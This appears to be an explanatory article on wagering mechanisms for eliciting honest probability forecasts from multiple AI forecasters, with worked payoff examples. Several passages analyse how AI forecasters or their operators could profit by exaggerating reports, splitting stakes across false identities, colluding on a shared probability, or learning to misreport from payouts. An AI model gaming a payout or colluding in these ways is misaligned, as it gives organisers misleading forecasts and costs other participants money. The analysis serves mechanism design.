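# Wagering mechanisms for honest probability forecasts from AI systems

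## The problem: paying several AI forecasters to be honest

A wagering mechanism collects probability forecasts from several participants at once. Each participant reports a probability for an event and puts up a stake, which is the most it agrees to lose. Once the outcome is known, the organiser redistributes the stakes from participants whose reports did badly to those whose reports did well. Economists and computer scientists developed the first such mechanisms for people betting on events like elections and sport. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) apply them to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*.

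AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rates several systems as equal to elite human forecasters, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. On another set of questions from summer 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points.

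An organiser who can call on many such systems still has to decide how much to trust each one. Averaging them all works poorly, and in Wilson's data a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The organiser usually cannot inspect the systems either. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the strongest forecasters are mostly specialised products of start-ups, with general-purpose models about six months behind. A start-up has little reason to show its pipeline to a customer. The organiser could ask each system how confident it is and weight its forecast by the answer, but Luo and colleagues point out that independent services may exaggerate to gain influence or reward. Requiring a stake gives them something to lose by exaggerating.

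The organiser wants a separate probability from each forecaster, which the price in an ordinary betting market doesn't provide. With separate reports, the organiser can discard outliers, weight forecasters by their track record, or see how much they disagree. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) add in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that a trader whose belief is close to the market price has little reason to trade, so the market doesn't reveal that belief.

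### Scoring one forecast

With a single forecaster and no stakes, a proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which the forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. If q is the belief, p is any different report and s is the score, strict propriety requires the expected value of s(q) to exceed that of s(p), with both calculated using the probabilities in q.

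The Brier score is the standard example. It pays 1 − (x − p)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher is better. Take a forecaster that believes 70%:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
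| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Reporting 90% instead of an honest 70% raises the score by 0.08 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.32 if it doesn't. The event is more likely to happen than not, but not four times as likely, so exaggerating lowers the expected score. In general, the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where p is the reported probability and q is the forecaster's own. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q.

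Some sensible-looking payment rules encourage dishonest reports. Suppose the organiser pays a forecaster who reports probability p an amount p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance then expects a payment of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when the report is 100%.

The quadratic term also means that a small lie barely reduces a forecaster's expected score. Misreporting a probability by 5 percentage points reduces it by 0.0025, so a forecaster with even a slight outside reason to misreport may well do it. A scoring rule controls only the incentives that come from the payment itself.

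### Who pays

Suppose the organiser pays each forecaster its Brier score in dollars. Ten forecasters that each correctly believe the probability is 70% cost an average of $7.90 per question. Subtracting a constant from every payment lowers the cost without changing the incentive to report honestly, but subtracting too much drives forecasters away. If the organiser subtracts 75 cents, which is what a report of 50% earns for certain, a forecaster at 70% still expects to earn 4 cents. If it subtracts 80 cents, that forecaster expects to lose a cent and stays away, as does every other forecaster whose belief is between about 28% and 72%. This is why Lambert and colleagues say that honest forecasts from separately paid individuals need an outside subsidy.

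Contests for AI forecasters rely on outside money. Metaculus (2026) offers bot makers a $50,000 prize pool for a season of 300 to 500 questions, or $100 to $167 per question.

A shared pool can do without this. Let two forecasters each put up a dollar, and let the one with the lower Brier score pay the other the difference. One reports 70% and the other 40%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.91 and 0.64, and the second pays the first 27 cents. If it does not, the scores are 0.51 and 0.84, and the first pays the second 33 cents. The organiser pays nothing in either case. Gains and losses sum to zero, which is the property of budget balance. (A weaker version lets the organiser keep a profit but never make a loss.)

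Each forecaster still does best by reporting its true belief, because this maximises its own expected score under a proper scoring rule and its report doesn't affect the other's score. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting maximises the expected payoff. Here honest reporting is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other participant does. With more than two participants, each can receive its own score minus the average score of the others, a rule that Lambert and colleagues trace to Kilgour and Gerchak. The maximum possible loss is the same for everyone under this rule, whereas weighted-score wagering lets each participant choose how much to risk.

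### The pari-mutuel pool

Racetracks have long used a simpler pool, the pari-mutuel. Participants bet for or against the event, and those who bet correctly share all the stakes in proportion to their own, so total payouts equal total stakes. Suppose Ann bets $10 and Bob bets $20 that the event will happen, and Cara bets $30 that it won't. If it happens, Ann gets $20 and Bob gets $40. If it doesn't, Cara gets the full $60.

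It has no dominant strategy. Lambert and colleagues show that a participant with belief q and stake w should back the event when q/(1 − q) is greater than (W₁ + w)/(W₀ + w), where W₁ and W₀ are the sums that others have bet on the event and against it. For a forecaster that believes the event is 70% likely, the left-hand side is 2.33. If others have bet $30 on each side and the forecaster stakes $10, the right-hand side is 1, so it should back the event. If they have instead bet $90 on the event and $20 against, the right-hand side is 3.33, so it should bet against the event even though it thinks the event is likely. A $10 bet on the event would return $8.40 on average, and the same bet against it would return $12.

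So a bet in this pool depends on both the forecaster's belief and its information about how others have bet. The bet also gives only a rough indication of the forecaster's probability. Even when Lambert and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that backing the likelier outcome is always the right choice, a forecaster that gives that outcome a 60% chance places the same bet as one that gives it 90%.

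### What forecasters make of each other

The two forecasters at 70% and 40% each expect, based on their own forecasts, to win 9 cents from the other. They cannot both be right, and what follows depends on whether the disagreement leads them to reconsider their forecasts.

Much of the theory assumes that forecasters have fixed beliefs (papers say "immutable beliefs"), meaning that they would not revise their probabilities on seeing what others report. The alternative is Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster starts from a prior probability and revises it according to how strongly new evidence favours one outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example: if a disease affects 0.1% of people and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for those who have it as for those who don't, a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A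 Bayesian forecaster can treat a rival's report as evidence in the same way.

If both forecasters start from a common prior, reason this way and care only about money, a rival's willingness to take the other side of a bet suggests that the rival knows something. Under well-known "no-trade" theorems, such players would not bet at all. Lambert and colleagues get around this by assuming that people also enjoy betting. That assumption fits people who bet on horse races, but the operator of a forecasting bot has computing bills to pay and probably doesn't enjoy the betting. An organiser who uses a balanced pool therefore doesn't need to pay for honesty, but may still have to pay forecasters to take part. Metaculus already helps cover its contestants' model and search costs, using donations from AI companies.

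Sealed entry is one practical way to keep reports from influencing each other. All participants commit their reports and stakes before the organiser reveals any of them. Forecasters can't see what others do, but they can still reason about what others will probably do, so sealed entry doesn't guarantee that their beliefs stay fixed. In the common-prior model that Lambert and colleagues analyse, everyone bets simultaneously, yet exact honesty is no longer optimal in general, because the total amount staked can carry information about the event. In their mechanism, the resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

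The assumption that forecasters' beliefs are fixed seems doubtful for AI systems when reports are public. The top system on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard writes its own search queries and retrieves new information before it forecasts, so it could find a rival's published probability and revise its own.

### Who the player is

A theorem about incentives needs somebody who wants the payoff, and with an AI forecaster it is not obvious who that is.

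The forecaster may be the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the AI system and receives the money. Contest rules treat the operator this way. In its 2024 bot contests, Metaculus paid a team's prize to an entity representing the group or split it among the members. On this view, the AI system produces a probability and the operator decides what to submit. The theorems assume that the operator understands the payout rule, can make the system submit any number the operator chooses, and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average winnings. The last assumption can easily fail. An operator who wants to top a leaderboard may prefer the 90% report in the table above, because it raises the best possible score from 0.91 to 0.99, even though it lowers the average score.

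The player may also be a model that somebody has trained or prompted to maximise a payoff. Luo and colleagues do a version of this with four frozen language models of seven to nine billion parameters. They attach to each a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a stake. Only this network learns, from the payouts the model receives. The probability comes from the frozen model's output, and the theory treats it as the model's belief. Applying the theory to a trained model assumes that training produces a payoff-maximiser, and again that the maximiser is risk-neutral and considers each question separately. Because the forecasting part is frozen, it could not have learned to misreport, so the experiments test how models learn to stake but not whether a model under pressure to maximise its payoff would misreport its forecasts. Applying the theory to a prompted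 model instead assumes that a model given the payout formula can work out what maximises it and adopts that as its aim.

The two readings lead to different worries. A model trained on the payouts of one account may learn to misreport in a way that increases those payouts, even if nobody intended it. It won't learn the benefits of a second account because it can't open one, but an operator can do so in minutes.

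### Timing, splitting and collusion

AI forecasters are awkward participants because they can choose when to enter, split a stake over several identities, and collude. People can do all of this too, but software makes it easy.

Forecasters who can see earlier stakes gain by waiting until the last possible moment to bet, and a program can watch the pool continuously until then. The forecaster at 70% in the pari-mutuel pool, for example, would back the event if the money were even but bet against it if the pool held $90 for the event and $20 against. If every forecaster waits, nobody supplies the information that the others are waiting for. Time-weighted pools discourage waiting by giving earlier stakes a larger share of the winnings. In its 2024 contests, Metaculus instead kept each question open for 24 hours, hid the community's forecast during that time, and scored only the forecast standing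 at the close.

Splitting one forecaster into several entries can pay under the rule that gives each participant its own score minus the average of the others. Suppose one forecaster reports 70% and two others report 40%. If the event happens, the first forecaster earns 0.91 − 0.64, or 27 cents, with a single entry. If its operator enters the same report under two names, each entry earns 18 cents, for a total of 36. The possible loss also grows by a third, but by its own forecast the operator's expected gain rises from 9 cents to 12. Metaculus allows one prize-eligible bot per user, and its general contest rules forbid entering again through other email addresses, identities or devices. Such a ban is only as effective as the organiser's ability to tell who is behind an account, which may be impossible in an open pool of anonymous programs.

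Forecasters can collude without using false names. Under the same payment rule, if the forecasters at 70% and 40% agree to report 55% each, and a third participant knows nothing of the deal, their combined payoff rises by 2.25 cents whether or not the event happens, all at the third participant's expense. Contest rules told people working together to submit only one bot, and Metaculus reserves the right to inspect a contestant's code. Neither measure would catch two separate companies whose systems had settled on the same 55%.

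## Setting the payout: weighted-score wagering

*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) introduced weighted-score wagering. Each forecaster chooses how much to stake, as in a pari-mutuel pool, but reports a probability separately from the stake. The mechanism pays each forecaster its stake times the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average score.

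### Two changes to the pari-mutuel pool

In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues reach this rule by changing the pari-mutuel payoff twice. Let w be a participant's stake and W the whole pool. Let s be 1 if the participant backed the right outcome and 0 if not, and let S be the total that the winners staked. The participant's net payoff in a pari-mutuel pool is

s × w × W/S − w

The difficulty comes from S in the denominator. It depends on how everyone else has bet, so the best bet does too. Multiplying every net payoff by S/W, the winners' share of the pool, removes the problem and leaves

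w × (s − S/W)

S includes the participant's own stake when it wins, so in either outcome, being right pays w × (1 − w/W) more than being wrong, whatever the others have done. The participant should therefore back the outcome it thinks is more likely.

In the earlier example, others had bet $90 on the event and $20 against it, and a forecaster that gave the event a 70% chance did best by betting $10 against it. After the rescaling, on average, that bet loses $3 and a $10 bet on the event gains 67 cents.

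As a result, less money changes hands. In the earlier pool with Ann, Bob and Cara, the winners hold half the money either way, so the rescaling halves every gain and loss. Ann wins $5 instead of $10.

The rescaled pool still collects only a bet for or against, because s is only ever 0 or 1. The second change lets participants report a probability and replaces s with a proper score that lies between 0 and 1. S/W then becomes the average of everybody's scores, weighted by stake, and the net payoff is

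stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

or, in symbols, wᵢ × [s(pᵢ, x) − Σⱼ wⱼ s(pⱼ, x) / W], where the sum runs over all participants, including the forecaster itself. Nobody can lose more than its stake, because no two scores differ by more than 1. The net payoffs sum to zero, so the pool is budget balanced.

### Why honesty is the best report

To see the incentive, separate the forecaster's own score from everyone else's. Its own score counts once in full and once inside the average, with weight w/W. The net payoff is therefore

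w × (1 − w/W) × (own score) − (w/W) × (sum of the other scores, each times its stake)

The forecaster's report affects only its own score, and the formula multiplies that score by a positive number that doesn't depend on the report. The forecaster therefore maximises its expected payoff by maximising its expected score, and under a strictly proper rule only the honest report does that. This holds whatever the others report or stake, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

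The argument assumes fixed beliefs. It also takes the stake as given, and that assumption causes trouble further on.

An honest forecaster also expects to gain by joining. If it believes the probability is q, it expects to outscore a rival that reports pⱼ by (pⱼ − q)² under the Brier score. Its expected profit is (w/W) × Σⱼ wⱼ(pⱼ − q)², which is zero if every rival also reports q and positive otherwise.

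### A worked example

Let Ann, Bob and Cara now report probabilities, with the same stakes as before:

| Forecaster | Stake | Report | Score if the event happens | Net payoff | Score if it does not | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | 80% | 0.96 | +$2.65 | 0.36 | −$3.68 |
| Bob | $20 | 60% | 0.84 | +$2.90 | 0.64 | −$1.77 |
| Cara | $30 | 30% | 0.51 | −$5.55 | 0.91 | +$5.45 |
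| Weighted average | | | 0.695 | | 0.728 | |

If the event happens, Ann's score beats the average by 0.265, so she wins that fraction of her $10 stake, or $2.65. Bob's score beats the average by less, but he wins more because he staked twice as much. Given their own beliefs, Ann expects a profit of $1.38, Bob $1.03 and Cara $2.15.

The pool is equivalent to a set of bets, one between each pair of forecasters. In each bet, the forecaster with the lower score pays the other the difference between their scores, multiplied by the product of their stakes and divided by W. For Ann and Cara the multiplier is 10 × 30 / 60, or 5. If the event happens, Cara pays Ann 5 × (0.96 − 0.51), or $2.25, and Bob pays Ann the other 40 cents of her winnings.

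The price of each bet is the midpoint between the two reports. Ann's bet with Cara is equivalent to Ann buying five contracts from Cara at 55 cents each, with each contract paying $1 if the event happens. Ann gains 45 cents per contract if it does and loses 55 cents if it doesn't. The number of contracts grows with the gap between the two reports. On average, the person whose report is closer to the true probability wins money from the other.

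Ann's expected profit grows with her stake, but more and more slowly. She expects $1.38 from $10 and $2.37 from $20, and no stake would raise her expected profit above $8.30. Because a larger stake always raises expected profit, a risk-neutral forecaster with fixed beliefs should stake everything it is willing to lose. The size of a stake may therefore mostly reflect how much money a forecaster has rather than how confident it is.

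### Which other rules would work

With the Brier score, the rule has five properties that Lambert and colleagues consider desirable:

- Payoffs don't depend on who the participants are.
- A participant's expected payoff rises as its report gets closer to the true probability.
- It falls as anyone else's report gets closer.
- If several participants make the same report, everyone else's payoff depends only on their combined stake. This makes the rule split-proof.
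- Multiplying all stakes by the same factor leaves each participant's share of the pool unchanged.

They then consider every rule that divides the pool among the participants and whose payouts vary smoothly with the reports. They prove that any such rule with all five properties must pay κ times the net payoffs above, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If κ is one half, for instance, Ann wins $1.33 instead of $2.65, and everyone is sure of getting at least half of their stake back. The natural choice is to set κ to 1, which puts the most money at risk. Dropping the last property only allows κ to vary with the size of the pool.

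The proof also shows where the Brier score comes from. As the report p changes, any smooth proper score changes at a rate of γ(p) × (x − p), where x is the outcome and γ is a nonnegative function that sets how sharply the score responds around each probability. For the expected payoff to depend only on the report's distance from the true probability, a report ten points too high must earn the same expected payoff as one ten points too low. This requires γ to be constant, which gives the Brier score.

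The second and third properties also mean that, of all the reports a participant could make, an accurate one is best for that participant and worst for everyone else. Lambert and colleagues show that each payoff must then be a sum of separate terms, one for each report. Anonymity and budget balance determine how those terms combine when all stakes are equal. For unequal stakes, the proof treats a participant who stakes $20 as twenty participants who each stake $1 and make the same report, which doesn't change the payoffs under a split-proof rule.

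An organiser can use another proper score, provided it stays between 0 and 1. Honest reporting is still the dominant strategy, and a forecaster that moves its report part of the way towards the truth still raises its expected payoff. But when two forecasters err in opposite directions, the one closer to the truth no longer always has the higher expected score. The spherical score, for example, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the reported probability. If the true probability is 90%, a report of 99% has an expected spherical score of 0.9010 and a report of 82% has 0.9005, although 82% is closer. This drawback seems small if the organiser has a reason to prefer another score. The same payout formula also works with scores for other quantities, such as the median of an uncertain number.

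### How much a lie costs

The incentive to be honest is real but weak. A forecaster that believes q and reports p lowers its expected payoff by

w × (1 − w/W) × (p − q)²

This is the expected Brier score lost by misreporting, multiplied by the stake and by the fraction of the pool that belongs to others. Suppose Ann exaggerates by ten points and reports 90%. She wins $2.90 instead of $2.65 if the event happens, and loses $5.10 instead of $3.68 if it doesn't. Her expected profit falls from $1.38 to $1.30, a loss of about 8 cents on a stake of $10. A participant who dominates the pool loses even less relative to its stake. With $90 in a pool of $100, the same exaggeration costs 9 cents.

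Now suppose the organiser publishes the stake-weighted average of the reports, and Ann gains 10 cents for every percentage point the average rises, perhaps because she holds contracts whose price follows it. Reporting ten points above her true belief lifts the average by 1.67 points, which earns her 17 cents and costs her 8. A larger or smaller exaggeration would be less profitable.

In general, her best exaggeration is v / (2 × (W − w)), where v is what she would gain if the average rose from 0 to 100% and W − w is the total staked by the others. Here v is $10 and the others have staked $50, so her best exaggeration is ten percentage points. If everyone staked ten times as much, it would be one point. The organiser therefore needs stakes that are large compared with what any participant could gain by moving the forecast.

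The same formula gives the reward for research. If the true probability is 80% and Ann's system currently reports 70%, finding the missing information is worth 8 cents to her on average. Extra searches and model calls may well cost more than that.

### Idle stakes

Most of the money in the pool goes back to the participants who staked it. In the example, $5.55 of the $60 changes hands if the event happens, and the participants' worst-case losses add up to only $11. Lambert and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that any participant that reports a probability other than 0 or 1 is sure to get some of its stake back. With the Brier score, a forecaster that reports 80% can't lose more than 64% of its stake, and one that reports 50% can't lose more than a quarter.

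A participant also cannot make a profit larger than its stake. In the earlier pari-mutuel pool, by contrast, a winning $10 bet against the event would have made a profit of $30.

The problem gets worse as forecasts converge. In *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) simulated several wagering mechanisms. In one of their models, forecasts move closer together as more participants join, and the fraction of the pool that changes hands under weighted-score wagering falls towards zero. AI systems trained on similar data and searching the same news could easily produce forecasts that are similarly close together.

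Idle money also undermines the proof of honesty. Suppose Ann believes the probability is 80% and can afford to lose at most $10. An honest report puts at most 64% of her stake at risk, so she can safely stake $15.62 instead of $10, which raises her expected profit from $1.38 to $1.98. If she dishonestly reports 70%, at most 49% is at risk, so she can stake $20.40 and expect a profit of $2.26. Honest reporting maximizes expected profit for any given stake, but a forecaster who chooses the stake and the report together, under a hard limit on losses, may prefer to move its report towards 50%.

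The 2008 paper suggests two partial remedies. One is to adapt the score to the question, because a score designed for a wide range barely separates informed forecasters who all expect a figure within a much narrower one. The organiser can run many small pools, each with half the participants, and use the other half's reports to choose a score that is sensitive within the expected range. Participants still have an incentive to report honestly because none of them can influence their own score function, but the rule is no longer split-proof.

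The other remedy returns to dividing the whole pool among the participants in proportion to stake times score. This allows profits of several times the stake, but an honest report is no longer exactly the best one. In the example, Ann would do about half a cent better by reporting 78% instead of 80%. The distortion shrinks in large pools, where one participant has little effect on the total.

### The double clinching auction

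Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) ask in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* how much of the unused stakes a mechanism can put at risk while still rewarding honest forecasts. Their standard is Pareto optimality. A pool is Pareto optimal if participants have no way to use the money left after the mechanism sets their bets for a side bet that, by their own beliefs, would benefit one of them without harming another. Ann and Cara's pool falls far short, because they still disagree by 50 points and have most of their stakes left.

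"The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering" proves that no mechanism without random payouts can be Pareto optimal while also being incentive compatible, attractive to join and certain not to lose the organiser money. Roughly, Pareto optimality requires two forecasters who disagree to bet all they have, at some price between their reports. At least one of them could then get a better price by reporting a number closer to the other's. An incentive compatible mechanism therefore has to leave some money unbet, and the double clinching auction is designed to leave little.

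It treats bets as purchases. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so the organiser always owes $1 on a pair. A forecaster who thinks the event is 80% likely values a yes contract at 80 cents and a no contract at 20 cents. The organiser sells equal numbers of each in two separate auctions.

1. The price starts at zero and rises. At each price, a forecaster demands as many contracts as its remaining money will buy, until the price reaches its own valuation and it drops out.
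2. Whenever the other forecasters together demand fewer contracts than remain, the forecaster in question "clinches" the difference at the current price.
3. The auction ends when the remaining demand no longer exceeds the supply.

A forecaster's report determines when it drops out, and the forecaster does best by dropping out exactly when the price reaches what it believes the contract is worth. The organiser sells as many pairs as it can while the lowest prices at which anyone clinches a yes contract and a no contract add up to at least $1, so it always collects at least the $1 it owes on each pair. Freeman and colleagues chose this rule so that nobody can profit by manipulating the number of pairs sold.

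Freeman and colleagues tested the auction on forecasts from a real contest about American football games, with simulated stakes. The auction put 97% of the money at risk when all stakes were equal, and 80% when a few participants held most of the money. Weighted-score wagering put 17% and 16% at risk in the same two cases. The auction also removes safe stake inflation, because a participant always has some risk of losing its whole stake.

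The trade-off is that the auction's incentives are only weak, meaning that a forecaster never gains by misreporting but may lose nothing either. For example, a forecaster that believes the probability is 80% may get the same contracts at the same prices if it reports 70%. But every misreport would be costly under some combination of rival reports, so a forecaster that is unsure about its rivals still has a reason to be honest. The organiser may also make a profit, which comes out of the participants' winnings. In the football simulations with unequal stakes, this profit averaged about $28 a game, when the average stake was $1.

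The auction also needs at least four participants, so Ann, Bob and Cara couldn't use it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with equal stakes, nearly all the money was at risk only when there were more than 30 participants. An organiser with half a dozen AI forecasters would benefit much less.

### Random payouts

Another way around the impossibility theorem is to let chance decide part of the payout. Lambert and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2008. The organiser flips a coin and, on heads, pays by the usual score. On tails, everyone whose report was on the right side of 50% gets a score of 1, and everyone else gets 0. Ann, Bob and Cara then win or lose $5, $10 and $15, as in the rescaled pari-mutuel. Honesty is still strictly best as long as heads is possible, but a small exaggeration costs nothing on tails. With a fair coin, Ann's ten-point lie costs her 4 cents instead of 8.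 This version therefore weakens the incentive to be precise, although it puts more money at risk.

Chen and colleagues turn these payouts into a lottery. The organiser calculates each participant's payout under weighted-score wagering, then gives the entire pool to one winner, with chances in proportion to those payouts. Everyone else loses their whole stake. If the event happens, Ann's payout would have been $12.65, Bob's $22.90 and Cara's $24.45, so their chances of winning the $60 are 21%, 38% and 41%. Cara has the best chance, even though her forecast was the worst of the three, because she staked the most.

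In theory, the lottery has every property discussed in the literature, including Pareto optimality, because no participant can be sure of keeping any money for a side bet. But whichever outcome occurs, each participant's average payoff is the same as in the ordinary pool. A risk-neutral forecaster should be indifferent between the two, and a cautious one should prefer the pool. Ann's exaggeration still costs her 8 cents on average. To measure her average payoff with a standard error of 8 cents, she would need about 900 questions like this one in the ordinary pool and about 80,000 in the lottery. An AI system that learns from its payouts would therefore get a very faint signal from the lottery.

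Their other design, surrogate wagering, adds less noise. For each participant separately, the organiser takes the true outcome and flips it with some known probability e. It then scores the report against this altered outcome, with a correction that makes the score right on average. The corrected score is

[(1 − e) × (score for the altered outcome) − e × (score for the opposite outcome)] / (1 − 2e)

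Suppose Ann reports 80%, the event happens, and the organiser has a 25% chance of flipping the outcome before scoring her. Three times out of four, the organiser keeps the true outcome and her corrected score is 1.26. The rest of the time, the organiser flips it and her score is 0.06. Her average score is 0.96, which equals her ordinary Brier score. The scores are more spread out than before, so more money changes hands.

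The organiser chooses the flip probability after seeing the reports and stakes, so that at least one participant could lose its whole stake but none could lose more. To eliminate profitable side bets, the organiser also pairs the participants at random and runs the procedure within each pair.

In the simulations, both the lottery and the paired version put almost all the money at risk, even in small pools. More than 80% of the pool changed hands in the lottery. Less changed hands in the paired version, but its payoffs varied much less, and accurate forecasters were more likely to avoid a loss. The paired version can also pay out based on unreliable information about the outcome, provided the organiser knows the error rates. That could help when a definitive answer takes months but a good indicator is available sooner.

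### Adding a subsidy

Lambert and colleagues describe two ways an organiser can add money to the pool to pay forecasters for taking part or for their research.

The simpler way is to add a lump sum M to the pool and divide the larger total in the same proportions. If the organiser adds $6 to the $60 and the event happens, Ann's profit rises from $2.65 to about $3.92, and Cara's loss shrinks from $5.55 to about $3.10. The rule keeps its five properties, and honest reporting remains the dominant strategy. Ann's ten-point lie now costs her 9.2 cents instead of 8.3, because the subsidy raises every payout by a tenth.

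However, a lump sum goes to everyone, including participants who know nothing. A forecaster with exactly the average score receives M × w/W just for staking money. With a $30 subsidy, Cara would make $6.68 even when the event happens and her forecast is the worst in the pool. A large lump sum therefore attracts uninformed participants and rewards them for staking more.

Alternatively, the organiser can join the pool as a participant, with its own prior estimate p₀ and a deposit of M. If the true probability is p, it pays a forecaster reporting pᵢ an average of

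M × (w/W) × [(p₀ − p)² − (pᵢ − p)²]

where W now includes the deposit. Forecasters profit from the organiser only if they are closer to the truth than its own estimate was. Suppose the organiser deposits $60 at 50% and the true probability is 70%. On average it pays Ann 15 cents and Bob 30 cents, but collects $1.80 from Cara, so the "subsidy" makes a profit of $1.35. At worst it could lose $7.50.

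This version discourages forecasters who know less than the organiser. If the deposit is small, it may also discourage those who know slightly more than the organiser but much less than their rivals, because they would lose more to those rivals than they gain from the deposit. Transfers between forecasters become negligible only when the deposit is large compared with all the other stakes. Each forecaster then earns roughly its stake times the amount by which it outscores the organiser.

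## Checking the incentives of a single forecaster

The proof that honesty is the best strategy in a weighted-score pool assumes that the forecaster has fixed beliefs, takes its stake as given, cares only about its average winnings and has no interest in the event or the forecast outside the pool. These assumptions can fail even for a forecaster that uses one account, works alone and enters at the same time as everyone else.

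### What the size of the pool reveals

The payout formula multiplies a forecaster's own score by w × (1 − w/W), where w is its stake and W is the whole pool. Honest reporting is still the forecaster's best strategy if it knows W, or if W is independent of the event. But under sealed entry the forecaster doesn't know W, and others may stake more when they have found good evidence that the event will happen. The forecaster's score is then multiplied by a larger factor, on average, when the event happens than when it doesn't, so its best report overstates the event's probability.

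Lambert and colleagues calculate the size of this bias for Bayesian forecasters with a common prior. If q is the forecaster's belief and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, its best report is

q − Cov(w/W, x) / (1 − E[w/W])

where E is the average given what the forecaster knows. The covariance is negative if the forecaster's share of the pool tends to be smaller when the event happens, and the report is then higher than the belief.

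Their example has three players, who can each stake between $1 and $10 or stay out. All start from a 50% prior. Player 1 learns nothing more and bets $1 for fun. Player 3 learns the outcome and stakes $10. Player 2 receives a signal that is always positive if the event will happen, and positive half the time if it won't. A negative signal therefore proves that the event won't happen, and player 2 stakes $10. After a positive signal, player 2 would lose money to player 3 on average, so it stays out.

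The pool therefore holds $21 when player 2 enters and $11 when it doesn't, and player 2 enters only if the event won't happen. On average, player 1's score is multiplied by 0.909 if the event happens and by 0.931 if it doesn't. Player 1 believes the probability is 50%, but its best report is 0.909 / (0.909 + 0.931), which is 42/85 or about 49.4%.

The bias can't be larger than s/(1 − s), where s is the share of the pool that the forecaster expects to hold. With m equal stakes, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. It is 25 percentage points for one of five equal participants and 2 points for one of fifty. A 25-point bias would be serious, but the actual bias should usually be far smaller than the limit. For example, if everyone else doubles their stake whenever the event is going to happen, a forecaster that believes 50% should report 52.6% in the pool of five and 50.3% in the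 pool of fifty. Because the limit depends on the forecaster's share of the money, one that holds half the pool could still be badly biased even among fifty participants.

An organiser can remove the bias by fixing both the stakes and the number of participants, because the multiplier is then constant. If stakes have to vary, the organiser can use the rule proposed by Luo and colleagues, which compares each forecaster's score with an average of the other participants' scores, so that the multiplier is the forecaster's own stake. Under this rule, gains and losses no longer sum to zero, and the organiser may have to cover a limited deficit.

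Other designs can go wrong in a similar way. One remedy for idle stakes was to let half the participants' reports determine the score used for the other half. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) examines a version with one forecaster whose signal is right 80% of the time and three whose signals are right 70% of the time. Each forecaster's score is multiplied by a factor that rises with two other participants' reports. Those reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so the best forecaster expects an average factor of 0.60 if it happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. When that forecaster believes 80%, its best report is 84.3%. The forecaster can't influence the factor, but its best report differs from its belief because the factor is correlated with the event.

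### Whether to enter, and how much to stake

An honest forecaster with fixed beliefs never expects to lose money, but a Bayesian forecaster may well expect to, because it can win money only from someone who knows less.

Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each receives an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. Each stakes $10. If the signals conflict, one forecaster reports 70% and the other 30%. If their beliefs were fixed, each would expect to win 80 cents. But the signals cancel out, so the event is 50% likely, and neither forecaster wins anything on average.

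Now suppose the second forecaster's signal is right 80% of the time. The first forecaster then loses an average of 25 cents per question and should stay out, which leaves the second with nobody to bet against. In a larger pool, the least informed participant leaves first, then the next, until nobody is left. This is the reasoning behind the no-trade theorems, and it is stronger when making forecasts uses resources.

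The three-player pool continues only because player 1 enjoys betting. Player 1 loses an average of 23 cents on its $1 stake, and this loss funds all of the other players' profits. An organiser can take player 1's place by entering the pool with its own estimate and deposit.

An intermediate stake is rarely the best choice. As with Ann, a forecaster that expects to win should stake as much as it can, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing, because expected gains and losses both grow with the stake. Lambert and colleagues add that somebody who expects to lose but enjoys betting should stake the minimum. An intermediate stake can be best only when the size of the pool carries information about the event.

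This is awkward for an organiser that wants to use stakes as weights, because a stake then shows only whether a forecaster expects to beat the pool, not by how much. Luo and colleagues deal with this by charging each participant c × w², where w is the stake and c is a constant. The best stake is then the forecaster's expected advantage over the others' average score, divided by 2c. If c is 0.01 per dollar, a forecaster that expects an advantage of 0.05 should stake $2.50, and one that expects 0.20 should stake $10. The organiser's deficit is at most 1/(4c), which is $25 in this example.

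### Forecasters that dislike risk

A risk-averse forecaster will accept a lower average payment in return for more certainty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who is paid 100 times the Brier score. If the analyst thinks an event has a 75% chance of happening, an honest report pays 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers that.

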